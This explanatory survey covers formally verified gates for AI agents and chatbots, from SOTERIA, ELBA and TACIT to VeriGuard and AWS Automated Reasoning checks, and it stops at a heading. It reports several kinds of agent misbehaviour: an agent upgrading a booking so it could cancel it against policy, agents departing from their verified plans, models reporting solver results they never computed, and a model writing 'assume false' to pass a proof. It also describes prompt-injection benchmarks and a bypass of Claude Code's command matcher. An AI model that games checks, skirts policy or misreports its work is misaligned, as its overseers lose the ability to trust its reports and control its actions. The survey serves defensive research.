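AWS Greenlight, the newest service, works mostly before the agent runs. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), a language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, data and logs of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, adds that Greenlight looks for combinations of access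 that permit an unintended action. Before accepting a change, a team can see which recorded calls the new rule would have blocked. AgentCore's gateway or an open-source sandbox then checks each call against the approved rules as it arrives.

In ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, AWS chief executive Matt Garman argues for the service by calculating that an error rate of 0.1% per step leaves about a 35% chance of success over 1,000 steps, and he promises proof that an agent can't break a specified rule. The arithmetic is roughly right if errors are independent (0.999 to the power of 1,000 is about 37%). But the figure is the chance that the agent finishes its task, which a gate alone doesn't improve. Blocking a bad call makes the error harmless, but the agent still has to find the right call.

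Shawn Bice, the AWS vice president responsible for AI services, was more careful, saying in Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* that the proof holds only for the policies and system that the customer has specified and modeled. The customer must decide which outcomes matter, and Bice calls the service one tool among several.

### Proving a plan and then enforcing it

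A gate that only blocks can leave an agent stuck, so *SOTERIA*, by He and colleagues, combines the two remedies. The agent first writes a plan in a small programming language, with steps, tool calls and conditions for each branch. As in the refund program, a checker goes through the plan and collects what must be true at each step, using each tool's postcondition as the tool's result type. The checker also logs the calls on each path. It then has to prove that every call meets its tool's precondition, that the plan never reaches a step with no branch open, and that every completed path satisfies the policy.

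For example, a plan to cancel an airline booking might look up the booking, check that the customer made it within the past 24 hours, and then cancel it. The policy also requires checking that no flight on the booking has departed. The log contains no such check on the path that ends in cancellation, so the proof fails and the agent receives the name of the broken rule. The agent can retry up to eight times. If no retry passes, it proceeds with the best partly verified plan, because a second safeguard is in place.

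He and colleagues don't allow loops in plans, so each plan has finitely many paths and the proof needs no bound on their length. But the proof covers only the sequences in the plan, and a language model may not follow its own plan, so the run-time monitor evaluates the same rules on the actual calls.

The experiment used 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs involving files, documents and command lines. Formalizing the policies took a few hours per benchmark and produced 98 rules. There were four baselines. One had no gate. In NeMo Guardrails, a language model judged each call. AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts checked rules at run time but had no plan. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. The table gives the success rate of the best baseline, followed by that of *SOTERIA*,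 in percent:

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

*SOTERIA* did better than the baselines in all twelve comparisons and recorded no violations, while the best baseline result was 93% of tasks without a violation. The monitor blocks exactly what the scoring counts as a violation, so any recorded violation would have meant a bug. The result therefore doesn't show whether any rules are missing or wrong, and He and colleagues report that they corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results.

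The success rates are better evidence, though the main results come from one attempt per task. In a repeat with five runs on the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 50.8% of the time with *SOTERIA* and 48.0% with AgentSpec, with overlapping confidence intervals. To save money, the repeat allowed only three planning retries instead of eight, so for this model the advantage over a plain run-time monitor may depend on allowing more retries. Planning is costly on the customer service tasks because the agent plans again at each turn of the conversation. GPT-5.4-mini's airline tasks cost about 12 cents each, compared with 3 cents without a gate.

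The paper also claims that safety doesn't have to come at the expense of usefulness. That holds on the τ²-bench tasks but not throughout Toolathlon. Without a gate, Opus completed 30.2% of the Toolathlon tasks, though it broke a rule in more than half of them. With *SOTERIA*, it completed 18.6%. Haiku's completion rate fell from 16.3% to 9.3%. The rules presumably forbade some of the lost work, but a company that uses such a gate in a similar setting can expect fewer finished tasks.

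He and colleagues also added the components one at a time on the airline tasks. With an unverified plan, GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations and Gemini 27. Verifying the plans reduced these only to 10 and 24. Breaking plans into reusable, already verified parts made many more of them pass the checker (65 of 68, up from 38 of 60), but there were still 12 and 22 violations. Only adding the monitor brought them to zero. The agents were free to depart from their plans, and evidently did, so the proofs constrained them very little. The plan seems to help mainly by telling the agent what to do next. Without a gate, Opus often gathered everything it needed for a retail exchange and then passed the customer to a human. It made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that called for one, compared with all of them when it had a plan.

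The NeMo baseline gives some idea of how well a language model works as the checker, an approach PolicyGuard (June 2026) also uses. Such a checker needs no formulas and can apply rules that nobody knows how to formalize. But on the airline tasks, the NeMo baseline raised the share of runs without violations by 12 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini, by 4 or less for Gemini and Haiku, and not at all for Opus. The checker was the same model as the agent, set to low reasoning effort, so a stronger or separate checker might do better.

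Formulas can also fail to rule out a workaround, as one of the paper's examples shows. A customer wanted to cancel two bookings. The airline allows cancellation of business-class bookings, so the agent, running without a gate, upgraded one booking to business class and then cancelled it. τ²-bench gave full marks because the booking ended up cancelled, but He and colleagues count the upgrade as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. Their formula for eligibility requires an earlier lookup that showed business class, insurance or another valid ground. The agent violated it only because it hadn't looked up the booking again after the upgrade. If it had done so, and had also checked that no flight had departed, it would have satisfied both of the paper's cancellation formulas. A two-call search for a way to cancel an ineligible booking would find this workaround if someone had described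 what an upgrade changes.

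## Checking programs a model writes before they run

He and colleagues kept loops out of their agent's plans, so their checker could go through every path. Many agents instead write ordinary code that loops, branches and calls tools as it runs. Types help a gate most with this kind of code, because one check before the first run can cover all the later ones, as with the shop's nightly refund program.

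The check usually sits inside a cycle:

1. The developer states the type that the program must have and lists the functions it may call.
2. The model writes a program.
3. A type checker compares the program with the stated type.
4. If the program fails, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
5. If the program passes, it runs.

No part of a rejected program has run, so each retry starts from a clean state. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a balance of 100. The model should subtract 50 and return the new balance as a number, but it writes one line that subtracts 50 and another that returns text. A language that checks types only at run time would change the balance before the second line failed. The paper's compiler rejects both lines before either runs, so the balance stays at 100.

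How much a pass guarantees depends on what the stated type can express.

### Types that control where data comes from

Zhou and colleagues built ELBA, a system in which agents write Haskell. Their running example is an agent that searches the literature and writes a bibliography. Every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer science publications, and two features of Haskell enforce this rule.

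The first is a hidden *constructor*, the function that builds values of a type. The bibliography library defines a type for trusted entries but keeps its constructor private. The agent can get a trusted entry only by calling the function that fetches a record from DBLP, and the function that appends to the bibliography accepts only trusted entries. A model can still write text that looks exactly like a DBLP record, but the append function won't accept it because it has the wrong type.

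The second is an *effect type*. Haskell's types describe what a computation may do to the outside world as well as what it returns. The standard function for writing files has the effect type IO, which allows almost anything. ELBA requires the agent's program to have the type BibIO, which allows only the library's own operations and code without side effects. A program that calls the standard file-writing function anywhere therefore fails the check. The agent can still sort, filter and loop freely. Its program can also call a model again, under the same restrictions or stricter ones.

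Zhou and colleagues prove that any property Haskell's type system guarantees for all well-typed programs still holds when a model writes some of the code, provided each generated program passes the type checker. Like Moon and Varshney's argument, the proof requires no assumptions about the model's behavior, but it does require that the type system actually guarantee the property. Haskell has a few features that let code bypass its effect types, so the agent's code must be written in Safe Haskell, a restricted dialect that disallows them.

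In a test on 100 topics, an ordinary agent with web search got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations, while ELBA made no such errors in 925. The type makes this result expected as long as DBLP is right, but it doesn't ensure that an entry is relevant to the topic.

A more informative comparison is with CaMeL, an earlier defense, on the workplace-chat tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in data the agent reads. CaMeL has a model write its whole program before it reads any of that data, while an ELBA agent can write more code in response to what it reads. With security policies on and the benchmark's direct attack in place, four models completed 195 of 420 runs with ELBA and 102 with CaMeL. Without policies the figures were 343 and 285, so both systems completed far fewer runs with policies on. ELBA took about three times as long to run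 as CaMeL.

The type checker enforces these policies together with LIO, an existing Haskell library that labels data with its origin and checks the labels while the program runs. A program that reads an untrusted web page and then writes to the user can pass the type check, but LIO stops it at the write. LIO is a run-time monitor like those in the earlier sections, and the effect type prevents the agent's code from bypassing it.

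The benchmark's attacks were too weak to test security, because none succeeded against any model, even without policies. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case by making any sub-agent that read an attack carry it out. Without policies, between 16% and 42% of the attacks then succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded, after the researchers discounted 29 false alarms in the benchmark's scoring. The share of tasks completed fell from 67%–76% without policies to 40%–48% with them, so the policies evidently block a good deal of legitimate work.

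### Typed holes and tracked capabilities

LACUNA treats a call to a model as a *typed hole*, a gap in a program where a value of a known type has to go. The developer writes a request in English at that point, and the surrounding code determines the type. When the running program reaches the hole, the model receives the request, the type and the surrounding code. The Scala compiler then checks the model's answer as if the developer had written it there. The answer may contain further holes, so an agent can split a task into smaller ones, each with its own type.

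Ordinary types don't limit which resources the code may use. An optional Scala feature called *capture checking* can do this. A *capability* is a value that a program must hold in order to do something, such as a file handle or a network connection. Capture checking records in each value's type which capabilities it can reach, so a snippet can use only the capabilities in scope at the hole. Matching the text of commands against a list is less reliable. Zhou and colleagues report that in March 2026, a bug in the coding agent Claude Code let forbidden commands through when they came second in a chain, because the matcher checked only the first command.

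*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same feature to protect secrets from the model that writes the code. Its system, TACIT, returns each secret file inside a wrapper. To process the contents, the agent must pass the wrapper a *pure* function, meaning one that holds no capabilities. A function that counts the letters in a password compiles, but one that copies the password to an ordinary file doesn't, because it must hold a file handle. The result is also wrapped, and when the agent prints it, the user sees the contents but the agent sees only a placeholder.

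The researchers ran 131 trials per model, most of them routine tasks with planted attacks and the rest open or disguised requests for secrets. With the wrapper, no secret appeared in either model's output. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. This mostly confirms that the implementation works, since the types rule out such leaks by design. The more useful finding is that the wrapper didn't reduce completion of routine tasks. Sonnet completed 99.2% of them with the wrapper and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% and 88.3%. Secrets can still leak through timing, because a pure function can run longer for some secrets than for others. The type system also doesn't cover external programs that the agent starts.

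Evidence is mixed on whether agents work as well in typed code as with ordinary tool calls. On the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, Odersky and colleagues found that typed Scala raised success by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points for three models. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, it lowered MiniMax's score from 43.3% to 41.7%. Zhao and colleagues, from the same laboratory, describe LACUNA's result on τ²-bench as on par with the ordinary agent, but in their table LACUNA scores 76.0% and the ordinary agent 90.0%, over 392 tasks.

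The two studies used different models, and their agents carried conversations forward differently, so the type check may not be the cause. A model's skill in Scala clearly matters, though. At most 8% of the snippets in the TACIT experiment needed a retry. In LACUNA, the compiler rejected 22% of the snippets that DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote for retail tasks and 89% of those that the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote for telecom tasks.

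Zhao and colleagues also ran LACUNA on AgentDojo, where 8 of 1,898 attacks succeeded. They point out that capture checking can't stop an attacker who steers the model into misusing a capability that the task needs.

### What a refinement would add

Refunds are such a case, because the agent needs the capability to pay them. None of these three systems uses refinement types or an SMT solver. ELBA combines Haskell's ordinary and effect types with run-time labels, and LACUNA and TACIT combine Scala's ordinary types with capture checking. The systems control which operations a program may perform and where data may flow. If the refund function takes an order number and a whole-number amount, all three accept a program that pays 500 dollars on order 7. Zhou and colleagues name refinement types as a next step, as do Zhao and colleagues.

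The shop could enforce the refund limit at run time with a hidden constructor. Its library would define a type for approved refunds, and a program could create a value of that type only by calling a function that fetches the records and tests 1 ≤ r ≤ paid − refunded. No program could then skip the test, but the test could still fail halfway through the night's batch.

To rule that out in advance, a checker has to reason about amounts. Suppose several refund requests are waiting on one order, and the shop wants a function that pays them in turn and never exceeds what is left. The shop writes the first four lines below in the verification language Dafny, and the model writes the rest:

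```
method PayQueue(requests: seq<int>, left: int) returns (total: int)
  requires 0 <= left
  requires forall k :: 0 <= k < |requests| ==> 1 <= requests[k]
  ensures 0 <= total <= left
{
  total := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < |requests| && total < left
    invariant 0 <= i <= |requests|
    invariant 0 <= total <= left
    decreases |requests| - i
  {
    total := total + requests[i];
    i := i + 1;
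  }
}
```

The "requires" lines are preconditions and the "ensures" line is the postcondition. In Liquid Haskell, the "ensures" line would become the refinement type of the result. The "decreases" line names a quantity that shrinks on every pass, which proves the loop ends.

The new element is the *invariant*, a condition that must be true before every pass through the loop. The checker can't follow a loop of unknown length step by step, so it uses the invariants to break the problem into three questions:

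- Do the invariants hold at the start? Yes, because total is 0 and left is at least 0.
- If they hold before a pass, do they hold after it? This is where the program fails.
- When the loop ends, do they imply the postcondition? Yes, because the second invariant is the postcondition.

For the failing step, the solver looks for values where 0 ≤ total < left, requests[i] ≥ 1 and total + requests[i] > left. One solution is left = 80, total = 60 and requests[i] = 30, a state that three requests of 30 dollars would produce. The model's code checks that some money is left but not that there is enough for the next request, so it pays one request too many and the total reaches 90.

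Tests could easily miss this off-by-one error, because requests of 30 and 50 dollars add up to exactly 80 and smaller queues never reach the limit. The model can fix the program by replacing `total < left` in the loop condition with `requests[i] <= left - total`. The solver then finds no counterexample, and the proof covers queues of any length.

The gate must keep the model from editing the shop's four lines. If the model could change the postcondition to "true", any body would pass. Dafny also has an "assume" statement, and a model that writes "assume false" can prove anything. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) scan generated code for such tricks before they accept a proof. Even a proof without such tricks covers only what the contract requires, and a body that pays nobody would satisfy this contract.

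### Proving the policy code

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses formal proof to check the gate's own code. A model reads a rule in English and writes a Python function that allows or denies each action an agent proposes. It also writes preconditions and postconditions for that function. Another step looks for ambiguities in the rule. The user resolves them or, if nobody is available, the model picks the most likely reading. The function must then pass generated tests. Finally, Nagini, a program verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function meets its conditions, and any error goes back to the model for another attempt.

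VeriGuard is the only one of the four systems that uses an SMT solver, which it does through Nagini. Its contracts express the same kind of condition as refinement types but are attached to a function instead of a type. Once the proof succeeds, the gate only has to run the function on each action.

Agent Security Bench is a collection of attacks on agents. About half of the attacks succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, and none succeeded with VeriGuard. A much simpler gate, in which a language model judged each action, also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 40.2% of tasks with it, compared with 63.3% with VeriGuard. Both security and task completion depend on how the gate responds to a violation. VeriGuard reached 63.3% by stopping only the offending tool call and telling the agent which rule it had broken. With the same policies, blocking the agent's whole action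 lowered task completion to 38.1%, and telling the agent without stopping the call let 11.9% of the attacks succeed.

Formal verification did not measurably improve security. When the researchers added the components one at a time, attack success had already fallen to zero before they added verification. Verification may still catch errors that this benchmark doesn't trigger, but the experiment gives no evidence that it does.

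VeriGuard also judged every request correctly on a test of access to hospital records. On a set of web tasks with rules about who may do what, its accuracy was 95.1% to 97.2%, depending on the model. Between 5% and 9% of the actions it blocked on the web tasks were allowed by the rules. With two of the three models, it missed 1% of the violations on these tasks, although the paper says VeriGuard blocks every violation on both tests.

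A model writes both the code and the conditions, so both can contain the same misreading of the rule, like the two versions of a manual that Anand and colleagues compared. Miculicich and colleagues accept that a person has to check the conditions. A language model also extracts the facts for each check, as in Winston and colleagues' gate, so even a correctly proved function can return the wrong verdict if the model gets those facts wrong.

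### Checking while the model is still writing

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of one) at a time. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) describes a checker that tests each token the model proposes to see whether the program so far, with that token added, could still be completed as a well-typed program. If not, the checker discards the token and considers another. The paper reports significantly better code from models with 2 to 34 billion parameters.

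Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the same method on the same six models, all writing TypeScript, and found the opposite. The models' code passed its unit tests more often without the checker in almost every setting, and never significantly less often. For the strongest model, Qwen 2.5 32B, the pass rates on one benchmark were 82.3% without the checker and 72.3% with it.

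The checker also rejects some valid programs. TypeScript lets a function call one defined later in the program, but this checker reads from left to right and doesn't support such calls. In one task, the model starts to call a function named isPalindrome before defining it. Once it has written "is", the checker rules out the rest of the name, so the model calls isNaN, a built-in test for "not a number", and the resulting program is well typed but gives wrong answers. In other runs, the model repeats itself until it hits the time or length limit. When the smallest model wrote programs without the checker, 4,231 of them compiled, and the checker would have refused 982 of those.

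The method works well when the checker accepts every valid output. Biagiola and colleagues showed this with TOML, a simple configuration file format. A complete syntax checker improved results by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. Removing features from that checker cut performance by up to 97%. For TypeScript, training the models to write what the checker accepts narrowed the gap but mostly didn't close it. So the method probably suits the fixed format of a tool call, especially with a small model, better than whole programs.

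It would also help little with the refund queue. After writing the faulty loop condition, the model could still have made the program correct by adding a second test inside the loop. The error exists only in the finished program, so a checker would have had no reason to discard any single token.

### How often models succeed

*Vericoding* is the name Bursuc and colleagues give to producing code and a proof from a formal specification. They gave nine models more than 2,000 tasks in each of three languages, usually with five attempts per task:

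| Language | How it finds proofs | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | SMT solver | 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus, for Rust programs | SMT solver | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | Proof steps that the model writes | 17.9% | 27% |

The paper's headline figures are in the last column. A builder with one model should expect results closer to the column before it, though running several models and keeping whichever program passes is legitimate, because the check doesn't depend on which model wrote the code. Likely reasons for the gap between Dafny and Verus include that Verus has to deal with overflow in machine numbers and that models have seen less Verus code.

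The models wrote code easily but had difficulty with proofs. In Dafny and Verus, writing a proof means finding invariants like the ones in PayQueue. Longer solutions failed more often, and most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines. In a sample of successful outputs, about 9% of the specifications were too weak.

These figures come from 2025 models, and progress has been fast. On an older Dafny benchmark, where the model only has to get existing code verified, the best single-model result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% about a year later, when all the models together reached 96%. *WybeCoder* (2026) combined automatic and interactive proof to raise its score on a set of Lean tasks from 15% to 55% with small computing budgets.

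Models still fail at harder tasks most of the time. *AxDafny* (2026) verified 28.0% of the hard problems in a set based on programming contests. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) cites end-to-end success rates of 5.51% for GPT-5.5 and 1.88% for Claude Opus 4.7 on another contest set, where Claude had a single attempt per problem.

A verified program may also take too much time or memory to be useful. *AxDafny* produced verified programs for 52 of 100 medium problems, and its researchers then translated them into Python and ran the contest's ordinary tests. Only 6 passed, while 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. None failed by giving a wrong answer, so the proofs may well be sound, but the specifications didn't limit how long a program could take. A nightly refund program also needs a time limit, and the simplest way to impose one is to stop the program when it reaches the limit, before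 it has paid anyone.

*Vero* (2026) counts a task on a whole software repository as solved only if the agent proves every specification. A gate that fails closed applies the same standard and rejects a program if only nine of its ten conditions are proved.

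## Checking answers written in ordinary language

Unlike a program, a sentence in ordinary language has no formally defined meaning for a checker to use. When the shop's chat assistant tells a customer "Yes, you can still get 50 dollars back", a gate can test the claim against the refund rule only after something translates the sentence into a formula. The translator is usually another language model, which makes mistakes, so the formula the solver receives may be wrong.

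AWS sells a gate of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), to companies whose chatbots answer questions about written policies. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how ARc works and measures how often it errs.

### Turning the policy into rules

ARc translates the policy document once, in advance, and then translates each answer as it arrives.

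ARc splits the document into passages, and a model writes SMT-LIB variables and rules for each statement it can formalize. If the result has a syntax error, the model gets the error message and tries again. ARc then merges the passages' rules into one set. Two passages may use different names for the same quantity, so ARc compares the variables' descriptions and unifies variables whose descriptions are close in meaning. If it misses a match, two rules about the same refund end up with unrelated variables, and the solver can't combine the rules.

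One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules, so finding the mistakes takes work. ARc offers three aids:

- An automatic check reports unused variables and rules that contradict each other.
- A reviewer can read the rules in SMT-LIB or in stiff "if … then" English. Fixed templates produce the English, so no model can embellish it.
- A solver generates test scenarios from the rules. Each scenario comes with the verdict that the rules imply, so if an expert disagrees with the verdict, the error must be in the rules and not in the translation of an answer.

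The rules have no quantifiers, but they may multiply one unknown by another. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that rules that do this may time out.

### Judging an answer

When an answer arrives, a model splits the question and answer into premises and conclusions. For example, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes the premise that the visitor has at least $50 and the conclusion that the visitor can enter the park.

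By default, three models translate the same text independently, and a solver compares the results. One translation supports another if it implies the other's "premise ⇒ conclusion" without contradicting the other's premise, so the formulas don't have to look alike. A translation's confidence score is the share of translations that support it, including itself. If two models translate the conclusion as "the park admits the visitor" and the third translates it as the opposite, the first reading scores 2/3 and the second 1/3. Neither reaches the default threshold of 3/3, so ARc reports the text as ambiguous and stops.

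Otherwise it judges the claim. M stands for the policy's rules, P for the premises and C for the conclusion. In the examples, the shop's rules are that past refunds can't exceed the price and that a new refund can't exceed what is left of the price.

| Verdict | Logical condition | What the customer said | What the chatbot answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | M and P can't both hold | "I paid 120 and got 150 back" | Anything |
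| Invalid | M and P imply that C is false | "I paid 120 and got 40 back" | "You can get another 90" |
| Valid | M and P imply C | "I paid 120 and got 40 back" | "You can't get another 90" |
| Satisfiable | M and P imply neither C nor its negation | "I paid 120" | "You can get 50 back" |

ARc tests for "impossible" first because contradictory premises would otherwise make every answer "valid".

A gate that fails closed should release only "valid" answers, but ARc doesn't enforce this. According to AWS, ARc returns its findings and the customer's own software determines whether to release the answer, so that software must be trusted too.

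A "valid" verdict also doesn't mean that the facts stated in an answer are true. One of An and colleagues' examples of a valid answer is "You qualify for parental leave since you've worked here for 18 months", under a policy that requires one year. The 18 months come from the chatbot's answer, so the verdict would be the same even if the employee had worked there for less than a year. The gate's builder has to take such facts from the company's records, as with the tool call that supplied its own price. ARc also ignores anything the policy has no variable for. In AWS's example, a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late, and the claim may pass if no variable records whether a note is genuine.

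### A visitor with $35.40

An and colleagues illustrate the method with a park's admission policy. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee for the discount. Visitors can also buy credits in packs of five, at $0.60 per credit. Each credit covers $1 of the admission fee, and credits can cover up to half of the fee. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. Visitors pay a 10% tax on whatever they spend.

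A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot answers that it isn't. The low-season price is $37.50. Without credits, the fee is $22.50 plus $10, or $32.50. With credits, the smaller discount raises it to $28.125 plus $10, or $38.125, but part of that fee is now payable in cheap credits:

| Credits used | Cost of credits | Rest of the fee in cash | Total with tax |
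|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $32.50 | $35.75 |
| 5 | $3 | $33.125 | $39.74 |
| 10 | $6 | $28.125 | $37.54 |
| 15 | $9 | $23.125 | $35.34 |

The visitor can use at most 15 credits, because 20 would cover more than half the fee. With 15, the visitor gets in with six cents left over. The solver finds this case and the one without credits, in which the visitor is 35 cents short. ARc returns the verdict "satisfiable" with both scenarios.

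An and colleagues asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, the same question, and both approved the chatbot's answer. Each rejected credits because of the smaller discount, without working out the price. A solver helps most in cases like this, where the better option looks worse at first.

The verdict is still a little odd because, read naturally, "$35.40 is not enough" means that no way of paying works, which is false. ARc's formulas can't express "no way of paying" because they have no quantifiers, so the number of credits becomes a missing fact instead of something the visitor can choose. The correct answer, "Yes, it's enough", would also be "satisfiable", and a strict gate would hold it back. An answer that mentioned buying 15 credits should pass, because it would supply the missing number.

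### What the 99% measures

An and colleagues based their main test on ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents whose answers often hold only under certain conditions. They kept 377 correct answers and made most of the 186 unacceptable ones by removing a condition, negating a claim or merging contradictory conditions. They ran all 563 items three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, using rules that nobody had vetted.

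In the strictest setting, where all three translations must agree, ARc accepted 169 correct answers and 10 unacceptable ones. An and colleagues report 99.4% "soundness", 94.4% precision and 14.9% recall. In logic, a sound checker never accepts anything that breaks the stated rule. Here the word means one minus the number of false acceptances divided by *all* decisions:

1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

A gate that rejects everything scores 100% because it makes no false acceptances, and one that accepts everything would still score 67% on this test because two thirds of the items are correct. Someone reading an approved answer needs to know instead what share of approved answers are wrong. ARc approved 179 answers, of which 10 were wrong, so that share is 5.6%, or about one in 18.

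The last column below gives the same figure for the other methods, calculated from the published counts:

| Method | Correct answers accepted (of 1,131) | Unacceptable answers accepted (of 558) | "Soundness" | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 6.8% |
| ARc, single translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 7.8% |
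| Model as judge, three agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 7.6% |
| Model as judge, extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 7.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 10.8% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 1.3% |

Requiring agreement removed 17 of the 27 false acceptances, but it also removed almost half of the correct answers. The share of errors among accepted answers fell only from 7.8% to 5.6%, so most of the improvement in "soundness" comes from accepting fewer answers.

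ARc compares less favorably with a language model judge than its headline figure suggests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking read the policy document directly, without formulas, and accepted 3.7 times as many correct answers as the strictest version of ARc. Of the answers it accepted, 7.3% were wrong, compared with 5.6% for ARc. That difference could easily be chance, because ARc's rate is based on only ten errors, some of which may be the same item counted in several runs. ARc can list the rules behind each verdict for an auditor to check, which the judge can't do.

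LINC, an earlier system that also translates text into logic, did better than ARc on both "soundness" and precision. But it failed to produce a usable translation in 696 of the 1,689 cases and accepted fewer than 7% of the correct answers.

An and colleagues defend their measure by saying that their customers, who run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day, want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. They acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, so they also report recall. They also argue that a correct answer that fails the check isn't lost, because the system can revise it or pass the question to staff. This is a fair argument for a bank, where one false promise of an interest-free loan can cost more than many delays. But the strictest setting held back 85% of the correct answers in this test, so staff or the revision step would have to handle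 most of them.

AWS's advertising is harder to defend. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance". The natural measure of detecting correct responses is recall, which was 14.9% in the strictest setting. Accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all verdicts that were right, was 42.4%. The announcement doesn't explain how AWS arrived at 99%. That figure may refer to the same "soundness", which Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) put at over 99% in the first version of their paper, published three months later. As for "provable assurance", the solver proves only that one formula follows from others, not that those formulas match the meaning of the policy and the answer.

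### Vetting the rules and revising the answers

In a case study on the airline Ryanair's refund policy, An and colleagues found that checking worked better when a person corrected the automatically translated rules. On 62 test items, correct approvals rose from 11 to 20, raising recall from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from 2 to 0. The corrections took several hours. About two thirds of the tests were not held out from the vetting, so the results are probably somewhat too favorable, and 20 approvals without an error are too few to rule out an error rate of 10%.

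The reviewer's hardest questions were about the document itself. The policy offers a refund for delays of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who flew anyway can claim it. Elsewhere it denies refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, then lists exceptions much later. The automatic translation turned both passages into strict rules. When a test question described a passenger whom the airline had refused to board, one rule granted the refund and the other denied it, so ARc returned "impossible". This verdict proved to be a good sign that the translator had missed an exception.

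ARc's findings can also help a model correct its answers. On vetted policies from six businesses, An and colleagues had a model use the findings to revise each rejected answer, and the share of valid answers rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds. Most of the gain came from "satisfiable" answers, where the two scenarios show which condition is missing. Ambiguous answers improved much less, because the fault was often in the policy's variables.

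A model can state the missing condition ("if you buy 15 credits") or invent a fact ("since you've worked here for 18 months"), and ARc could accept either. The experiment doesn't distinguish between them. But there is some evidence that ARc accepts fewer unsupported answers than a judge model does after repeated revision. The ConditionalQA test includes 14 questions that the documents can't answer. After up to ten rounds of revision, a single judge model had accepted answers to all 14, a panel of three judge models had accepted answers to 9, and ARc had accepted an answer to 1.

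Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average because of the three translations, so three rounds of revision could add most of a minute to a conversation.

### Where translation goes wrong

Some errors occur because the model drops a "not", writes "some" for "all", or leaves out a condition, and the resulting formula is still well-formed. Others occur because the sentence is ambiguous. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, give the example "Every student read a book", which can mean that all the students read the same book or that each read a book, not necessarily the same one. They cite an audit in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate reading. Such a sentence has no single correct formula on its own, though the surrounding text may settle which reading the writer meant.

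Real documents also rely on unstated assumptions. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied confidentiality agreements from an existing dataset, where each item pairs a contract passage with a claim and a label for how the two relate. One passage limits the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed", and the claim is that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. The claim follows only if the agreement states that purpose, which most lawyers would assume. Applying strict logic, Wang and colleagues changed 89 of 400 labels from "follows" or "contradicts" to "neither". If a translator omits such assumptions, the gate will reject claims that lawyers accept. If it adds them, a language model is choosing which assumptions to read into the contract.

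Five models then translated the passages and claims, and Z3 checked whether each claim followed. The results matched the strict labels for 42% to 75% of items. Two of the models scored below the 48% they would have got by always guessing the most common label. The overall score understates the method's value to a gate, though, because many of the errors were overly cautious, and the dangerous error is treating an unsupported claim as proved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made that error on 20.3% of items when it judged the text directly and on 3.9% when it translated the text and Z3 decided. The rate also fell for the other four models, though for one it fell only to 12.6%.

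Wang and colleagues also asked the same models to run the solver and report the result. Accuracy was higher, at 59% to 83%, but the models often hadn't executed the formulas and reported labels that differed from the solver's results. A gate therefore has to call the solver from its own code.

### Translating back and forth

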